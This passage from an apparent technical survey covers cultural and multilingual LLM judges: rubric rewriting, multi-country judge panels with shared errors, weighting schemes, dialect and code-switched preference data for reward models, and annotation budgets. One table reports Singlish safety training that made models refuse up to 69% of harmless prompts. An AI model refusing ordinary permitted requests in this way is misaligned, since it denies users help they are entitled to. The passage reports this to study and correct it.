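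A developer can avoid this problem by writing the norm into the prompt. Vo and Koyejo had GPT-5 grade models' explanations of cultural situations against a description of the relevant norm, such as what an object symbolizes in a particular country. On 400 explanations, its scores correlated with those of three trained annotators at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. They did not test GPT-5 without the descriptions, so it is unclear how much the descriptions contributed to this agreement.

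Written norms also tend to describe a whole country. Of the 78 cases where the judge and the annotators disagreed strongly, 38% involved distinctions between groups within a country, such as religious or ethnic groups. Someone also has to write each norm. Vo and Koyejo could take theirs from existing datasets, but a developer grading answers to whatever users ask can't.

### Why a clearer rubric may not bring the judge closer to people

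When judges disagree about a criterion, an obvious response is to clarify its wording. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this without using human labels to guide the edits. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into clauses. Five judges applied every clause to a sample of items, and the editor rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most, adding examples on which the judges had been unanimous. As a control, the editor did the same to an equal number of other clauses.

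The clearest result came from SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings. The "human" column gives the rank correlation between the five judges' average score and the experts' average rating.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

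Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another but not with the experts. The change in agreement with experts was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible. On the other two datasets, medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. All three datasets are in English.

Disagreement among judges shows that a clause has more than one reading, but not which reading people have in mind. Suppose three judges think "suits the occasion" means a wedding gift the couple asked for, two think it means whatever local custom prescribes, and Japanese raters mean the custom. Then 4 of the 10 pairs of judges agree with each other, and 40% of the judges agree with the raters. If the editor rewrites the clause to specify the couple's wishes, all 10 pairs agree, but no judge agrees with the raters. If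 the rewrite specifies custom, the judges agree with each other and with the raters. Without labels from Japanese raters, the editor can't tell which rewrite is right, and a model that has read mostly English may well choose the couple's wishes.

Human raters also apply standards that a rubric's text doesn't contain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges came closest to human raters when a grade's description pointed to something visible in the text being graded. The judges differed more from the raters, all in the same direction, when the description's meaning seemed to depend on what the raters knew from elsewhere. Raters of one set of essays by English learners, for example, apparently compared them with other learners' essays, which a judge that sees only the rubric cannot do. The researchers could not rule out other causes, such as biases that the judges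 share from training or a reluctance to give top grades.

To clarify a criterion such as "the tone is appropriately polite" in Korean, someone has to write down what Korean raters already know, and disagreement among judges doesn't provide that knowledge. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

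### Choosing among the four changes

None of the four changes has yet produced a clear overall gain in agreement with native speakers. The evidence is best for combining examples with definitions, which helped judges find more of the thick errors that native speakers recognize but also caused more false alarms. Translating the rubric has had mixed results, depending on the judge. The evidence for writing local norms into the criteria is high agreement, measured without a control. The evidence for personas is weaker still, because none of these studies compares the same judge with and without one.

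The best prompt depends on the judge, so developers have to test the two together. *ALBA* (2026), a benchmark for European Portuguese, tested judge prompts in Portuguese and English, with two to five examples and several judge models, to find the combination that best matched human judgments.

The missing test of personas would take little work. Ayad and colleagues already have labels for 372 scenes, and could run one judge on the scenes twice, adding a sentence that names the annotators' country the second time. If the judge's agreement with the annotators rose in Nigeria and Egypt, where annotators agree with one another, the persona would be working. In France, the labels are probably too noisy to tell.

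## Panels of judges from different regions

A developer can give the same question to several models from companies in different countries and combine their verdicts, instead of naming a country in the prompt to get a local view from one model. An American-built judge and a Chinese-built one may make different mistakes, in which case a vote or an average would cancel some of them.

### The original jury

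Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, replaced one large judge, GPT-4, with three small ones from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge scored answers without seeing the others' scores. The panel used the majority vote when answers were marked right or wrong, and the mean when they were scored from 1 to 5, because three judges often had no majority on that scale. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) on three sets of English questions.

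| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but it beat its best member by at most 0.014 in kappa and lost to Haiku on HotpotQA. GPT-4 was also easy to beat on Natural Questions, where telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel did more to reduce favouritism. A model's score was most inflated when the model judged itself, and only one of a panel's three members would be doing that.

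The cultural version of the idea assumes that models also differ in whose norms they apply. Some designers create these differences with personas. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes ChatEval, in which each judge gets its own persona, the judges debate an answer over several turns, and a majority vote or an average determines the score. Others pick models with different backgrounds. *A Progressive Evaluation Framework for Multicultural Analysis of Story Visualization* (Kapuriya, Hatami and Buitelaar, 2025) uses a panel of Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Maya, which was chosen for its strength on culturally sensitive tasks.

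### Whether a model's origin predicts whose taste it shares

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with images rather than text. They generated 626 images, half showing American food, fashion and architecture and half showing their mainland Chinese counterparts, and paired each with a question of taste or judgment. Five American and five Chinese raters answered every question on a scale of 1 to 5. One example is convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality but many people in China regard as fresh and reliable.

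Raters within each group agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese), but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. The groups agreed on which images were American and which were Chinese, so they disagreed about the images' value, not about what they showed.

Six models, three from American companies and three from Chinese ones, then rated the images. Lee and colleagues varied four things and measured how much the models' ratings differed from each group's.

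| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Prompt in English or Chinese | Correlation with the raters moved by less than 0.06 |
| American or Chinese persona | Error moved by roughly 0.5 points |
| Model built in the US or China | Chinese-built models leaned towards the Chinese raters by about 0.1 points more |
| Five images with human ratings added to the prompt | Error against the American raters grew by 0.04 to 0.09 points |

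The two groups of people differed by 1.77 points on average, so an effect of 0.1 is tiny. The effect also disappeared when the researchers measured agreement by correlation instead of error. The next table gives each model's smallest error across ten versions of the prompt, measured against raters from the same culture as the image.

| Model | Company's country | American images, American raters | Chinese images, Chinese raters |
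|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | US | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| GLM-5 | China | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | China | 0.66 | 0.68 |

GLM-5, a Chinese model, came closest to the American raters on American images. The Chinese models had lower average error than the American models in both columns, mostly because Llama 4 Scout did poorly in both. If models reflected the tastes of their home country, the American models should have had the lower average error in the first column and the Chinese models only in the second.

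On Chinese images, all six models' scores were closer to the Chinese raters' scores than to the American raters'. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, while the American raters gave many of these images low scores, so the models ended up closer to the more generous Chinese raters without necessarily having absorbed Chinese taste. Lee and colleagues had also chosen many of the images because the two groups were likely to disagree about them, so a different selection could have put the models closer to the American raters. Either way, a panel with three members from each country would have leaned in the same direction as the individual models.

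Personas had more effect. The models' average error was 0.81 when the persona matched the culture of the image and 1.09 when it didn't. But this gap may have arisen because mismatched personas raised the error, rather than because matching ones lowered it. In six of the twelve combinations of model and culture in the table above, the lowest error came from an English prompt with no persona, although eight of the ten prompts had a persona. None of the personas made the models use the bottom of the scale as American raters did. On images that the Americans rated 2 or lower, the models gave ratings that low only 22% to 27% of the time, even with the most effective American persona.

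The human examples made the results worse, and it made little difference whose examples they were. The models already gave too few low scores, and after seeing one example of each score from 1 to 5, they mainly gave more 5s.

These results come from ten raters, all fluent in both cultures, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The results may not carry over to text, where a judge also reacts to the language of an answer. The nearest evidence for text is about answering questions rather than judging answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adapting models to a region helped them no more in that region than elsewhere. Qwen-SEA-LION, built for Southeast Asia, beat the Qwen model of the same size by 5.5 points overall, with no significant extra gain in Southeast Asia.

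### Judges from different countries make the same mistakes

The riddle study also used a mixed panel, though not for that reason. Native speakers wrote 6,191 riddles for 62 communities, such as Konkani speakers in India, and 28 versions of current models tried to solve them. Native speakers scored most of the answers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored most of the rest.

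On answers that two native speakers both scored, each judge agreed with the speakers about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, against 0.80). But the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. When a native speaker had accepted an answer that differed from the reference, such as another name for the same game, each judge rejected it 25% to 29% of the time. They rejected only about 5% of the answers that the speakers had marked simply as correct. Both judges worked from the same reference answer, so a judge from any company will probably reject an alternative name it doesn't know.

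Shared errors limit how much a vote can help. Suppose three judges are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4%.

If two-thirds of each judge's errors are common to all three, the judges are all wrong together on 16.7% of questions, and so is the majority. On the other 83.3%, each judge is independently wrong 10% of the time, so at least two are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of them, or 2.3% of all questions. The majority is therefore wrong on 19.0% of questions and right on 81.0%.

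| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, two-thirds of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 82.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 83.3% |

A panel of three judges still gains 6 points, which may be worth the expense, but adding more judges after that helps little. The gain is also uneven, because a panel corrects only the mistakes that its members don't share. If all three judges prefer the couple's registry in the Japanese wedding example, the majority is wrong every time.

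Large panels do show this ceiling. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label sentence pairs in three tests of language inference, which ask how one sentence bears on another. Counting only whether each label was right, the 32 judges were worth about two independent votes. A common formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes in n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ:

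n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.48, a panel of 32 judges is equivalent to about 2 independent ones. The tests support choosing panel members whose errors differ, though they did not involve culture. In panels of five and seven, replacing up to two of the strongest judges with ones ranked 15th or lower raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong judges mostly gave the same verdicts. Finding such replacements requires labelled data, and a model's country of origin is a poor substitute.

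### Agreement among models and agreement with people

A developer without labels might take agreement among a panel's judges as a sign that they are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages from Watts and colleagues' dataset. Three people had scored each answer. The five judges were GPT-4, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large 3, which come from American, Chinese and French companies. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

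| What they scored | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

On the last two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less.

Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the scores of one to five judges and compared each average with the mean score of two people. They also compared the third person's scores with that mean. They conclude that on the two subjective criteria, no number of judges like these would match the third person. The table converts their reported angles to correlations. The last column estimates how five people would have done, using the Spearman–Brown reasoning from the previous section.

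| What they scored | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (projected) | One person | Five people (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Averaging the scores of five judges closed most of the gap between one judge and one person. On hallucinations, the projected limit as judges are added is so close to the single person that the difference may not matter. But this comparison favors the panel, because averaging removes random noise from the judges' scores while the one person's scores still contain it. The panel falls well short of five people, even on task quality, and adding more judges barely helps.

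Choosing judges from different companies also didn't guarantee different views. On a separate set of health questions, the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

### Ways to combine the verdicts

A majority vote counts every judge equally, although some are much more accurate than others on a given language or place. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that treating unequal judges as equally reliable can make the combined verdict worse. Suppose judge A is right on 85% of questions about Japanese etiquette, judges B and C are right on 60%, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 76.8% of the time, so A alone would be more accurate.

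Weighting the judges separately for each locale avoids this. If their errors are independent, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.73 for A and 0.41 for B and C. A then outvotes the other two in Japanese, and another judge may do so in Swahili. But the developer must know each judge's accuracy in each locale, and an estimate from 100 labels by native speakers has a standard error of about 4 points. Giving the Chinese models more weight on Chinese questions would require no labels, but the results of Lee and colleagues give little reason to expect a gain.

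Averaging scores has a different weakness, because one generous judge can raise the result. Kapuriya and colleagues used the mean of their three judges, arguing that the median discards extreme scores and can let one model dominate. Maya scored cultural fit much more generously than Gemini or Qwen, which raised the panel's average. All three judges may also have been too generous. For Hindi versions of cartoon stories, the panel gave the best open image model an average of 3.69 out of 5, while Hindi speakers gave it 2.22 on a much smaller sample. The panel's ranking of stories matched people's moderately well on cartoons and poorly on stories from real life, where the scenes vary more.

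A developer can also leave disagreements between judges unresolved. Nguyen and colleagues kept a score only when both judges gave the same one, and they recommend sending the rest to native speakers. The judges disagreed on 1.78% of answers. Two native speakers disagreed about whether the answer was right on 27% of those, compared with about 3% of the others. A majority vote would have given some of these disputed answers a confident label.

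| Rule | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Only the verdicts | Two weak judges outvote a strong one |
| Mean score | Scores on similar scales | One lenient judge raises every score |
| Weights by locale | Native speakers' labels for each locale | Labels are scarcest where judges are worst |
| Unanimous verdicts only, people decide the rest | Native speakers for split cases | Errors that all the judges share pass unnoticed |

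For questions of taste, Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of people separately. Averaging the ratings of American and Chinese raters would produce an opinion that neither group holds.

### What a panel costs and what it cannot supply

In 2024, the three models in Verga and colleagues' jury together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. A verdict that takes 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens therefore cost about $0.0017 from the panel and $0.013 from GPT-4 Turbo. The panel was cheaper because it used cheaper models, and three judges each priced the same as the one they replace would cost three times as much.

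A cascade saves money by using a cheap judge first and a stronger one only when the cheap judge is uncertain. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) points out that one such cascade from 2025 measures a single judge's uncertainty, not disagreement between judges. If the first judge were confident in a wrong answer about a local custom, the cascade would never pass the question on.

Native speakers cost more per verdict, but a panel can reduce how many verdicts they have to give. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that native speakers would need to review only 100 to 115 of a new leading model's roughly 6,000 answers, with rules, existing human labels and the two judges scoring the rest. Communities where the judges agree poorly with people, such as Swahili speakers in Kenya, need more native review.

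Combining verdicts cannot supply knowledge that every judge on the panel lacks. One Konkani riddle asks for a layered sweet made at Christmas. The answer is *bebinca*, a pudding from Goa, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both answered *kuswar*, the platter of Christmas sweets that includes it. If those two models judged answers to the riddle without a reference, they would probably agree, so the rule that sends split verdicts to people would not catch their mistake.

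In two communities, speakers of Lumasaba in Uganda and Mongondow in Indonesia, no model solved more than 22% of the riddles. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English raised five strong models' accuracy from 22.1% to 32.4%. This closed only about a fifth of the gap with their accuracy in well-resourced languages, so most of the difficulty wasn't the language. Web search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 points, though the writers had designed the riddles to resist a simple lookup. The judges in the riddle study could score answers well partly because native speakers had written the reference answers. Users' questions don't come with reference answers, so an extra judge helps only if it knows something about the place that the others don't.

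## Adding dialect and mixed-language text to preference data

Further training might supply knowledge that every judge on a panel lacks. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that African American Language (AAL, which other papers call African American English) was scarce in the preference data used to train many popular reward models.

A developer can add dialect at low cost by rewriting preference data that already has labels. For example, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" might have a refusal as the better answer and "1234" as the worse one. The developer rewrites the prompt in African American Language (AAL) as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", rewrites the answers too, keeps the label, and trains the reward model on both versions. The extra pair should correct errors like one in Mire and colleagues' tests, where a reward model preferred the refusal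 in the standard version but "1234" in the AAL version. The same method applies to code-switching, where speakers move between languages within a conversation or a sentence, as in "Mera parcel kahan hai, can you check?"

### Three ways to train on the rewritten pair

Write x′, y′⁺ and y′⁻ for the dialect versions of the prompt, the better answer and the worse answer. Plain data augmentation treats the new pair as one more training example, so the loss becomes

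L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) − log σ( r(x′, y′⁺) − r(x′, y′⁻) ).

This teaches the reward model to rank two dialect answers correctly. But it leaves a constant offset against dialect in place, just as the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a language offset. A penalty on the difference between paired scores reduces the offset:

α [ ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x′, y′⁺) )² + ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x′, y′⁻) )² ].

A developer can apply the consistency loss described earlier for translations and paraphrases to dialect as well. They can also mix dialect and standard English within a preference pair, with the better answer in dialect and the worse one in standard English in some pairs, and the reverse in others.

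Suppose the better answer deserves 1 point more than the worse one, and the model takes 0.8 points off any dialect answer. The table shows each method's total loss over its two comparisons, with α = 1.

| Method | Loss with the 0.8 offset | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Paired-score penalty (penalty term only) | 1.28 | 0 |
| Mixed pairs | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The penalty and the mixed pairs both push the offset towards zero, but the mixed pairs do it more gently and also keep teaching the model which answer is better.

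### Why one correction for all dialect text fails

Adding a constant to every dialect score can't replace retraining, because reward models also make more ranking errors in dialect. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench items, in the original English and in rule-based translations into African American Language (AAL). All 17 picked the better answer less often in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Both answers in each AAL pair were in AAL, so adding the same constant to both scores would not change which one ranked higher.

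The scores don't shift in one direction either. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models reasoning problems in standard English and in AAL, each followed by the same correct answer. The table shows the average score for the standard version minus that for the AAL version, and the difference that remains after adding the mean gap, about 0.06, to every AAL score.

| Type of problem | Gap | Gap after the correction |
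|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | +0.37 |
| Maths | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Planning | −0.14 | −0.20 |

The correction barely helps on algorithms and makes logic and planning worse. A separate constant for each type of problem would work better, but users don't label their questions by type. A constant can also go out of date. In one family of reward models, the gap was +0.41 for a version built on the base Llama 8B and −0.19 for a version built on the instruction-tuned model, so the first version's correction would roughly triple the second version's bias. A developer also can't just raise the scores of dialect words, because when Yang presented individual word fragments as complete answers, fragments found only in dialect text, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in standard text.

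These gaps are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation for any type of problem. They come from the wording of the prompt, since the answer stayed the same. Like a language offset, they would therefore mostly cancel out in online reinforcement learning and matter more for a shared pass mark.

A paired-score penalty shrinks the gap between the two scores in each pair, whether the dialect version scored too low or too high. But the bias changes with the type of problem, so the developer probably needs dialect pairs for every type. A model that has learned to ignore dialect in maths problems may not ignore it in planning problems.

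Another of Yang's experiments suggests that standard English data can't replace dialect data. It compared gradients, the changes a text would make to a model's weights during training. Across nine base models, the gradients from the standard and AAL versions of the same problem had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. However, these gradients came from predicting the next word, not from ranking answers, so the result might not hold for reward models.

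### The nearest experiments

Nobody appears to have published a test of a reward model trained on dialect or code-switched preference pairs. Yang trained no models, and Mire and colleagues only measured the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports the closest test of a model that gives scores. The researchers had a model score tweets on a set of traits, then fine-tuned it to give each AAL tweet the score it had given the standard English version. The bias shrank for only half of the traits, and its direction did not change. The fine-tuning also treated the standard English scores as correct, so any errors in them would have carried over to the AAL scores.

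Wu and colleagues, whose penalty on paraphrases made reward models more robust, also tried adding the paraphrases as ordinary training data. The table shows how each method changed accuracy, in points, compared with standard training.

| Type of item | Augmentation, altered items | Penalty, altered items | Augmentation, original items | Penalty, original items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +2.5 | +4.3 | −0.6 | −3.1 |
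| Hard chat | +0.5 | +3.6 | −3.1 | −4.2 |
| Safety | −2.7 | −2.2 | −4.8 | −5.7 |
| Reasoning | +1.1 | +3.2 | −1.4 | −1.7 |

Outside safety, the penalty improved performance more on altered items, while augmentation reduced performance less on the originals. The reward model was trained on absolute scores rather than preferences, so augmentation already pushed each paraphrase towards the original's score, which it wouldn't do under the Bradley–Terry loss. The gap between the two methods could therefore be wider for a typical reward model. Paraphrases in standard English are also an easier case than dialect, because the model already handles them well.

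Fine-tuning on real dialect has had modest effects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open language models on tweets in African American Language (AAL) and their standard English translations. Phi-4 gave both versions the same sentiment label 74% of the time. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, raised this to 78% with data from a set of 7,000 tweet pairs. Activation steering, which involves no training, raised it to 86%. It adds a vector to the model's internal state as it runs, pointing from the model's representation of standard English towards its representation of AAL. Across the six models, LoRA gained 2 to 5 points and steering 4 to 14. Steering might also work on a scalar reward model, which has internal states too, but the researchers didn't try it.

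The evidence on code-switching comes from simpler tasks and earlier stages of training. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey, reports that synthetic mixed text improved models at identifying what a user wants and picking out details from the request. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for developers, calls explicit exposure to mixed text essential and cites models trained on it that beat much larger ones. Another survey, *A Two-Way Street* (2026), describes a less favorable result, in which removing bilingual documents from a model's pretraining data cut its translation score by 56%, but because parallel translations were missing, not code-switched text. None of this work trained a judge, although Yin's judges gave less stable verdicts on mixed text.

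### Dialect that no speaker would write

Mire and colleagues made their AAL text with two sets of rules. The ten rules in the first set change grammar, and three AAL speakers judged each rule acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. If five such rules apply to one sentence and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are acceptable could be as low as 64%. The second set changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

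All 17 reward models gave the rule-made AAL answers lower scores than the standard versions. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, nine models scored the AAL version significantly higher and six scored it lower. Tweets aren't answers to prompts, which may explain part of the reversal. But if a developer trains a penalty on rule-made text, it may mostly teach the model not to lower scores for odd spelling, and have little effect on how it scores AAL written by people.

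Counting dialect features is a poor substitute for a speaker's judgment. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. One reward came mostly from a classifier that detected up to 135 grammatical and lexical features of dialect. GRPO produced the highest density of these features, but an LLM judge rated its output the least dialectal of three training methods in all three varieties, and human raters didn't rank it first in any. One model wrote "align with me core values", using a real Northern British feature where few speakers would. Each variety had two human raters, who agreed weakly, so their results are only suggestive.

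Native speakers can rate a sample of the rewritten text for naturalness, and the developer can drop or fix the rules that produce the worst sentences. Starting from text that speakers wrote and translating it into standard English is safer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* took this approach, using Gemini to translate 17,479 African American Language (AAL) tweets into standard English and then back. Three native speakers judged 2,000 of the results for meaning, sentiment and naturalness. All three agreed on the naturalness of the original tweet in 87.0% of cases, and of Gemini's AAL version in 79.6%. None of the three came from the South, so a wider panel might have disagreed more. For preference data, the developer would need speakers to write prompts and answers rather than tweets, which costs more than running rules over an existing dataset.

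Machine-generated code-switched text needs the same check. In *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025), annotators compared pairs of model-written sentences that were meant to mix languages, and the researchers had to allow for pairs in which neither sentence did.

### Labels that stop being true

Augmentation assumes that the better answer is still better after rewriting. Mire and colleagues made the same assumption when they measured the 4-point drop, and they checked it only on a limited number of examples. If a share f of the labels reverses and a reward model has true accuracy A, its measured accuracy becomes

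(1 − f)A + f(1 − A) = A − f(2A − 1).

The 17 models averaged 78% on the standard English items, so if rewriting reversed about 7% of the labels, that alone would explain the whole drop. Nobody has counted the reversed labels, though nothing suggests there were that many.

Some reversals are easy to predict. If the user asks for a formal cover letter, a dialect version of the better letter may lose to a clumsy one in standard English. If the prompt asks for a sentence with correct spelling, the rules may misspell the better answer, as when they changed "upload" to "uploat" in one of the AAL answers. Words can also have one meaning in a dialect and another in standard English. *DialectGen* (2025) added a separate "polysemy control" loss to address this problem in image generators.

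Rewriting a pair of answers in dialect can change which one is better, and checking that the meaning is unchanged doesn't catch every such reversal. A cover letter in dialect, for example, can mean exactly the same as the original but no longer be the better answer. Native speakers should therefore see a sample of the rewritten pairs without their labels and choose the better answer in each. The developer can then drop the pairs where their choice contradicts the label and use the sample to estimate how many reversals remain in the rest of the data.

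The mix of labels matters as much as their accuracy. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) used text from local forums to train a language model to refuse harmful requests in Singlish, the English creole of Singapore. DPO trains on pairs of answers, which they had only for harmful prompts, and in those pairs the refusal was always the preferred answer. KTO, a related method, learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it could also use harmless prompts. Automatic classifiers scored the results.

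| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| DPO, harmful prompts only | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO, harmful prompts only | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO, harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 30.6% |
| Supervised, then KTO, both kinds of prompt | 8.7% | 1.0% |

Lim and colleagues report a 99% overall reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The last column matters more here because a reward model trained on Singlish pairs in which the refusal is always preferred could learn to reward refusals of any Singlish prompt. The developer should therefore also rewrite harmless prompts in Singlish, with the helpful answer preferred.

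### Differences that speakers care about

A paired-score penalty trains the judge to give an answer the same score in AAL and in standard English. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored a standard English answer higher than the same answer in AAL. A penalty would weaken that preference, but some AAL speakers may share it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites other work that found Black users want to choose when a model uses AAL. If a user asks for a reply in AAL or in Egyptian Arabic, a judge that ignores dialect can't reward the model for complying.

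Training can also bias a judge towards dialect. For DPO, Painter and colleagues paired each answer with its dialect version and always marked the dialect version as better. These pairs teach a model to use dialect, but a judge trained on them would favour dialect even when the user wanted standard English.

A developer can rewrite only the prompt in dialect and leave both answers in standard English. The reward model then learns to understand a dialect speaker's request without learning anything about which variety the reply should use. The answers also resemble most of those the model will score, since language models usually reply in standard English.

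If the developer also wants to rewrite the answers, native speakers should first compare the same answer in both varieties for a sample of prompts. The penalty is appropriate where they have no clear preference. If most of them choose one variety, such as standard English for a cover letter or AAL for a message to a cousin, the developer should add their choice to the data as a preference pair and leave that kind of prompt out of the penalty.

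## Dividing an annotation budget among languages

Most of the remedies so far need native speakers, whether to label preference pairs or to check rewritten dialect. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many labels to buy in each language. MENLO has about the same number of pairs in every variety, while the multilingual part of HelpSteer3 follows ChatGPT usage, so it has about 15 times as many Chinese pairs as Indonesian ones. The best split depends on what labels cost, how quickly extra labels stop helping, and how much a label in one language improves the judge in another.

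### What a label costs

Ayad and colleagues paid their annotators a crowd-sourcing platform's standard rate for each country. Hourly rates ranged from $5 in India to $15 in Germany, with $7 in Nigeria and $13 in the United States. The 1,860 labels in the main round cost $3,022.50, or about $1.63 each, which matches these rates if every label took ten paid minutes. On that basis, an Indian label cost $0.83 and a German one $2.50. Two pilot rounds cost another $2,362.50, or 44% of the total spent on annotators. Everyone worked in English, so the prices are for countries, not languages. Speakers of a small language may be harder to recruit and cost more.

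Preference labels can be cheaper. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, estimates that its human labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. It used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. Labels from a language model cost far less. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid $0.0011 for each preference label from GPT-4o on school maths problems, about 1,500 times less than Ayad and colleagues paid per human label.

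Buying more labels doesn't help if they are bad, though. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to Skywork's starting set barely improved the reward model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters. GPT-4o's Swahili labels also include its errors in Swahili, and adding more of these labels won't remove those errors.

Human labels vary in quality too, because raters in some countries agree with one another more than others do. The Spearman–Brown formula from the section on local rubrics can be rearranged to give the number of raters needed for a reliability of R when pairs of raters agree at κ:

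n = R(1 − κ) / (κ(1 − R)).

The table applies it to the agreement that Ayad and colleagues measured, with R set at 0.8.

| Country | Price per label | Agreement (κ) | Raters needed | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $1.17 | 0.543 | 4 | $4.67 |
| United States | $2.17 | 0.359 | 8 | $17.33 |
| India | $0.83 | 0.132 | 27 | $22.50 |
| Germany | $2.50 | 0.195 | 17 | $42.50 |
| France | $2.17 | 0.103 | 35 | $75.83 |

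Labels are cheapest in India, but an equally reliable result costs more there than in the United States. These estimates are rough because each country had only 31 scenes and about five raters. Some of the French disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion. If so, paying 35 people would measure how French opinion splits, which a single label per item can't show.

### The split with the lowest total error

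Suppose the judge's error in a language is k/√n, where n is the number of labels in that language and k is how hard the language is for the judge. Each label costs c, and the developer gives the language a weight w. One more label reduces the weighted error by about wk/(2n^(3/2)). At the best split, the last dollar must buy the same reduction in every language, or else moving a dollar would help. So wk/(c·n^(3/2)) is equal across languages, which means that

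n is proportional to (wk/c)^(2/3).

In an invented example, a $10,000 budget covers two equally important languages with k = 10. Labels cost $1 in language A and $3 in language B.

| Split | Labels in A | Labels in B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of labels | 2,500 | 2,500 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
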